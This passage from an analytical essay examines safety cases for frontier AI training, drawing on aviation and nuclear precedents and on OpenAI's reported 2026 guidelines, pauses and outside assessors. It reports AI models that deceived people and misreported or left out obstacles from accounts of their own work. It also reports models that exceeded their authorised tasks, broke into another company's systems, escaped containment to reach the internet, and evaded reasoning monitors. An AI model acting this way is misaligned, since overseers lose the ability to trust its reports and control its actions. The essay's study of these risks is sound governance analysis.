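Thirty years of flying had made the Nimrod seem safe by the time its safety case was written. A new AI model has no such record to reassure its developers. They can also retrain it within weeks or months, while the RAF would have had to rebuild a fleet. For both reasons, developers who write a safety argument after training should be less prone to justify what already exists.

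The first difference is reduced because developers can rely on the records of a model's predecessors. Anthropic's pilot report covers certain future models in advance, and OpenAI may leave a model report unchanged if the model is similarly safe or safer. Both are reasonable ways to avoid repeating work, but after ten launches without a disaster, the people who assess the eleventh may well expect to approve it. A lack of history is also a disadvantage, because nobody knows a model that finished training last week as well as the crews at RAF Kinloss knew the Nimrod.

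With AI models, time pressure takes the place of familiarity. A developer that releases a model late can lose customers to a rival within weeks, so it is in a similar position to the owner of the finished reactor waiting to start up. Unlike the reactor's owner, the developer both writes the safety argument and decides whether it is good enough.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in the company's internal tests the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, the model sometimes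 turned to external tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

So an assessment of a finished model led to a refusal, which critics of late safety cases say they almost never see. OpenAI rejected the result of the reinforcement learning but kept the pre-trained base model, which it hoped to use for further reinforcement learning and for building later GPT-6 models. At Sellafield, BNFL's engineers had to redesign a whole plant twice when the safety department objected. Rejecting a design wastes much less work when developers can return to an intermediate stage.

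Other circumstances also made the refusal easier. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a strong model. Customers would also have noticed the faults, since hardly anyone wants an assistant that misreports its work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. The safety and commercial explanations may both be true, as at Trawsfynydd, where the regulator cited safety and the owner cited money. But the cancellation is little evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved and whose dangers they couldn't see.

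There is no sign that a safety case was involved in OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1. The published accounts describe tests and a judgement about whether the model met a bar, but no structured safety argument. Anyone who thinks that good tests and people willing to act on them matter more than a written safety case can cite GPT-6.1 as evidence. OpenAI made the decision itself and has not published a threshold that shows where the bar was.

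Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. It does not report whether OpenAI built the new model from GPT-6.1's base. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its public account of the model's tests and safeguards, came out the same day and has a section on "Blocker Deception".

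In a summary quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This fault is at least related to one that contributed to the failure of GPT-6.1, though it may well be milder. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the programs that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and containment, limited who could use the less restricted versions, and released the model. The faults may have been small enough to accept with those safeguards, but the safeguards include monitoring, and the model had become better at evading one kind of monitoring.

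## AI training runs: safety cases required before training continues

On 28 September 2026, the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also published guidelines for dealing with such faults while a model is still in training. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run is one planned stretch of training. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It says that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. (The Nimrod's safety case didn't reach that standard either.)

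The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. They don't cover pre-training, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they don't cover using models inside the company or releasing them to the public.

### From July to September

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company was using smaller runs to study how the models behaved, test its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment before going ahead.

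A preliminary safety case should prompt this kind of work, but a small run provides limited evidence about a large one. If a model tried something forbidden once in every 10,000 tasks, for example, a small run of 1,000 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of showing the behaviour even once, while a run of a million tasks would produce about a hundred attempts. The large run also trains the model for longer, so it may learn to do things it never tried in the small one.

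On 20 September a research model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The guidelines came out during this pause.

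Both pauses followed incidents, and there is no sign that a safety case prompted either. The response took less than three months, compared with nearly five years between Piper Alpha and the offshore regulations. But those regulations were law, whereas OpenAI wrote its own guidelines and expects to keep changing them.

### What the documentation has to argue

The technical part of the guidelines covers alignment, containment and monitoring. The alignment argument is mostly about what the training rewards. Reward hacking is when a model finds an unintended way to score well, and the model will do it more often if graders keep rewarding it. OpenAI therefore wants people and AI agents to review the tasks, and graders to penalise attempts to cheat. It also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set levels at which this would block the run. Automated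 graders shouldn't see the model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out reasoning that looks bad.

For containment, developers have to show that the model can't escape its training environment. OpenAI suggests using partly trained models to attack the environment and find its weaknesses. For monitoring, developers have to show that someone would notice misbehaviour quickly enough to stop the run.

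The invented example below shows how such a safety case might look for a training run that teaches a model to repair software. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

- Top claim: the run can safely continue to the next checkpoint.
  - Claim: the training doesn't reward cheating. Evidence: a review of 500 tasks, and a trial in which the graders rejected 200 known cheats.
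  - Claim: the model can't reach anything outside its training environment. Evidence: a report from a team that spent two weeks trying to get out with the help of the latest checkpoint.
  - Claim: staff would notice an attempt in time. Evidence: drills in which the monitor caught 97 of 100 staged attempts.

OpenAI intends these protections to back each other up. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company relies more on containment and monitoring during training because it is less certain at that stage that the model is aligned. A single cause could defeat both, as it could with the EPR's two computer platforms.

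Suppose containment fails in one escape attempt in 1,000 and the monitor misses three in 100. If the failures are independent, about three attempts in 100,000 will succeed unnoticed. But if every model clever enough to get out is also clever enough to fool the monitor, one attempt in 1,000 will succeed unnoticed, which is more than thirty times as many. A safety case for a training run would need to address whether the failures are independent, with better evidence than separate tests of the two protections. The September incident is mildly encouraging, because OpenAI says its monitor detected the model's contact with an outside chatbot after containment had failed.

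In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but worries about their reliance on lists. A developer can deal with every risk on a list and still miss an important one that isn't on it, like the makers of the school gate who never thought of children riding on the frame. The guidelines do include a check on whether the list of remaining risks is complete. They also include dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", where people imagine that the run has gone badly and explain why. This is close to what Leveson and other critics of safety cases have asked for.

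Mowshowitz also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This matters for the safety case because, if only successful attempts count, better containment will make the model look better aligned.

### Who can stop a run

Several senior people review the documentation, and each can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for its safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews.

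Individual vetoes have an advantage over a majority vote because one sceptic is enough to stop training. If three reviewers judged independently and each had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal weakness, at least one would spot it about 88% of the time. But colleagues who have followed the same project for months are unlikely to judge independently. Three organisations looked at the Nimrod's safety case, and all seem to have started out believing the aircraft was safe. Mowshowitz would ideally give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff as well, so that they aren't all held at one level of management.

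Performance reviews could also work against safety, because incidents are rare and missed deadlines are easy to see. A research lead who expects to be blamed for an incident has a reason to be careful, but presumably also gets credit for a successful model.

OpenAI has since made part of this a rule. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case. OpenAI's researchers presumably start many such jobs, so several may share one case, and the rule alone doesn't show how closely anyone reads the cases. The Nimrod's auditors praised the management of a hazard log even though the fatal hazard was rated tolerable in it. There is no public sign yet that anyone at OpenAI has used a safety case to refuse or change a run.

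The post of 18 November describes training as part of a longer sequence. OpenAI first trains and tests a model in a closed environment (the research stage), then lets its employees use it for practical work (internal deployment), and then lets outsiders use it (external deployment). The model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI says it relies more on alignment and on controls around the model as access widens. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The committee is further from the research than the managers with vetoes, but it belongs to the same organisation.

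### What is already settled

By the time a developer starts reinforcement learning, it has already chosen the model's architecture (the basic structure of the network) and its data, and has finished pre-training. The case for the run can still affect a good deal:

| Decision | Before the run starts | Partway through the run |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, data and pre-training | Settled, unless the developer switches to another base model | Settled |
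| Tasks and grading | Open | Open for the rest of the run, and the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Access to tools and networks | Open | Open, though tighter limits can't undo earlier access |
| Monitoring | Open | Open, and a better monitor may find old misbehaviour in the records |
| Length of the run | Open | The developer can stop early |

For the model as a whole, a safety case required before training continues is closer to an interim safety case than a preliminary one. It may still come early enough to address the behaviour that worried OpenAI in GPT-6.1 Astra. Deception about finished work could well come from tasks and grading, which a reviewer could change before the model has learned anything from them. But if the designers chose an architecture that does most of its reasoning in a form people can't read, whoever writes a later safety case can only report that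 monitoring is difficult.

OpenAI wants documentation before a run *continues*, which implies that it could reissue the safety case at checkpoints, using evidence from the training so far. The danger is that a run already under way gains the advantages of an existing system. If a developer has spent six weeks and a lot of money on a run, a reviewer who wants to go back to the third week has to justify throwing away half the work.

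The idea that a safety case could cover training is older than these guidelines. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already counted designing, training and fine-tuning as parts of the "development" that a developer might have to justify. OpenAI now requires a safety case before one of those parts, reinforcement learning, can continue. It may have chosen reinforcement learning because models act during it, with tools and access to computers, and because the September incident happened there. During pre-training a model only predicts data, so it has much less opportunity to break into anything.

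### Too little to argue from

The main objection to going further back is that nobody knows, before pre-training, what the model will be able to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sets out the evidence in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a lower score is better. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, we can convert each score into the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

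| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 (still to come) | About 50% | Unknown |

Going from 37% to 45% sounds like a small improvement, and Pachocki says it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects more new abilities to appear in the next range. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he admitted OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. As chief scientist, he is also one of the people who would read a safety case under the guidelines and could veto the run.

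The York team knew which engine controller failures could kill people, but an AI developer can't complete the list of hazards before pre-training. A cyber test, for example, is useful only if someone suspects that the next model might be good at hacking.

The separate case for pre-training that Hilton and colleagues suggested in 2025 is still possible, because it would only have to justify going on to the next step. The developer could base its argument on things it controls, such as what it has left out of the data, who can access the finished base model, which tests it will run at intervals and which results would make it stop. These would mostly be undeveloped claims, like the York team's, but they would commit the developer before it had spent the money.

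A developer could also follow Cant and Mahony's advice to assume the worst, for instance by designing the containment for a model that is extremely good at hacking. This works only for dangers that someone has thought of, and the worst case for a general model has no obvious limit. The exercise would still have been useful before the summer of 2026, because hacking was already a known danger.

A developer can also delay pre-training until it is better prepared, even when it faces competition. Anthropic recently put off pre-training new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents, and there is no indication that a safety case was involved.

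### One case or several

Feakins and colleagues object to a separate case for pre-training because the phases affect each other. The same objection applies to OpenAI's guidelines, which cover only the middle phase. Suppose the pre-training team argues that dangerous knowledge in the data is acceptable because later training will teach the model to refuse. The reinforcement learning team then takes the base model as given and argues that its run adds no new danger. Each argument might be reasonable on its own, but nobody has shown that the model will reliably refuse.

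A fault in one model can also spread to another whose own safety case looks sound, because a developer may use one model to write training data for the next or to grade its answers. A partial remedy in the guidelines is for developers to track where they have used a model's output, so that they can remove the effects if the model turns out to be misaligned.

Separate safety cases can therefore work only if developers can revisit a claim about the data when they discover something during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's published sequence includes reviews before moving to the next stage, and its guidelines mention the ability to roll a model back, but returning to the data stage would mean training another model.

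York researchers, including Hawkins and Habli, had already published a method for joining the phases. Their 2021 guidance, known as AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), has engineers build the safety argument alongside a machine-learning component. The engineers work through six stages:

1. describe the component's role in the larger system;
2. turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component;
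3. collect data that suit those requirements;
4. train the model;
5. verify it with data that the developers didn't use;
6. install it and check that the requirements still hold.

Each stage adds evidence and a piece of the argument, and a poor result can send the engineers back to an earlier stage.

Suppose a self-driving car needs 30 metres to stop, and its engineers require the camera system to recognise a pedestrian at 40 metres. They can check whether the training images include enough people at that distance, at night, in rain and in wheelchairs. If too few of the images show people in wheelchairs, the engineers collect more. Supporters of early safety cases hope for this kind of result, in which work on the safety argument leads engineers to improve the data before the system is trained.

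The method works because the camera system has one task. The engineers can derive its requirements from the car, and its dangerous errors are mostly missing a person or detecting one who isn't there. More training won't give it unrelated abilities, such as attacking computer networks. A general model has no fixed list of tasks, because its users choose them after release, and nobody can say which data would be enough to cover whatever they might ask. The most worrying hazards may also come from abilities that nobody requested.

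AMLAS would suit some of the systems around a general model better than the model itself. OpenAI uses classifiers to monitor its models' internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Such a classifier has a fairly fixed job, so engineers could specify what it must catch, how quickly and how often, and then collect examples to train and test it. The fit is still imperfect, because each new model may have learned different ways to hide what it is doing, a problem that pedestrian detectors don't face.

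### Limits that would apply to pre-training

OpenAI's most recent proposal, reported on 1 December, would apply to the phase that its guidelines leave out. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose limiting how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main measure would be perplexity, used with other tests.

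*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that perplexity is essentially a score for pre-training. A developer would therefore have to make its argument before or during pre-training, when it could still choose a different architecture or train a smaller model. Thresholds in this form would produce something much closer to a preliminary safety case than the September guidelines do.

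The proposal also partly addresses the problem of unknown abilities. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A developer can prepare for this without knowing what the next model will be good at, for example by choosing an architecture that reasons in readable text and trying out its monitors on smaller versions. The evidence would still come from earlier models, and Pachocki himself expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of tests. He wants developers to agree on standards for attacking each other's assumptions, including "red-teaming safety cases" before a model's first use.

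Perplexity has weaknesses as a trigger. Pachocki concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their scores, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Lower scores are better, so a company could stay just above a limit while making the model far more capable through reinforcement learning. The other tests would have to catch this, but they may not cover new abilities.

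InfoCom notes that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Altman and Brockman argue that without common standards, the more careful companies lose out, and they cite the September pause as a sacrifice OpenAI made without knowing whether rivals had comparable rules. Their argument is a fair reason to want a regulator or a binding agreement, but also a reason to expect companies to be less cautious until one exists.

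### What outsiders can check

The public can read the guidelines but has to trust OpenAI about most of what lies behind them. The perplexity scores come from the company's internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. The people with vetoes over training are all OpenAI managers, so nobody outside the company can stop a run. The UK's AI Security Institute recognises that risks now appear earlier, during development, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

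On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* connects the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which OpenAI had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. Two of the assessments are directly relevant to safety cases for training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including faults that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce, a research laboratory, will examine the alignment tests OpenAI uses after training and will see some of the safety case documentation.

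Apollo Research, another of the assessors, has set out its work almost as a safety case. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the four claims it will assess:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards;
- strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

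The claim about monitors supports the claim about internal use. If a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, a clean record from internal use is much weaker evidence of safety. Because Apollo has stated the claims in advance, readers will be able to see which ones it could support.

The assessors' findings depend on what OpenAI lets them see. Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may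 ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

The rules on publication are somewhat better than the rules on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

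More access would not solve everything, because there is so much evidence to examine. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Inspectors of the Magnox reactors could measure a crack in a weld and argue about what it meant, but an assessor of a training run may first have to find the worrying episodes among a vast number of records, using tools whose mistakes are hard to spot.

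None of the assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. To test this, someone would have to compare the approved safety case with what happened in the run, checking whether the run used the graders that were reviewed, whether staff responded to the alerts, and whether anyone recorded a dissent that the leaders then overruled. METR's assessment of the largest run could provide evidence of what happened, but the comparison also requires the run's safety case, if OpenAI wrote one. OpenAI's description of METR's agreed access lists checkpoints, training records and monitoring records but does not mention the safety case.
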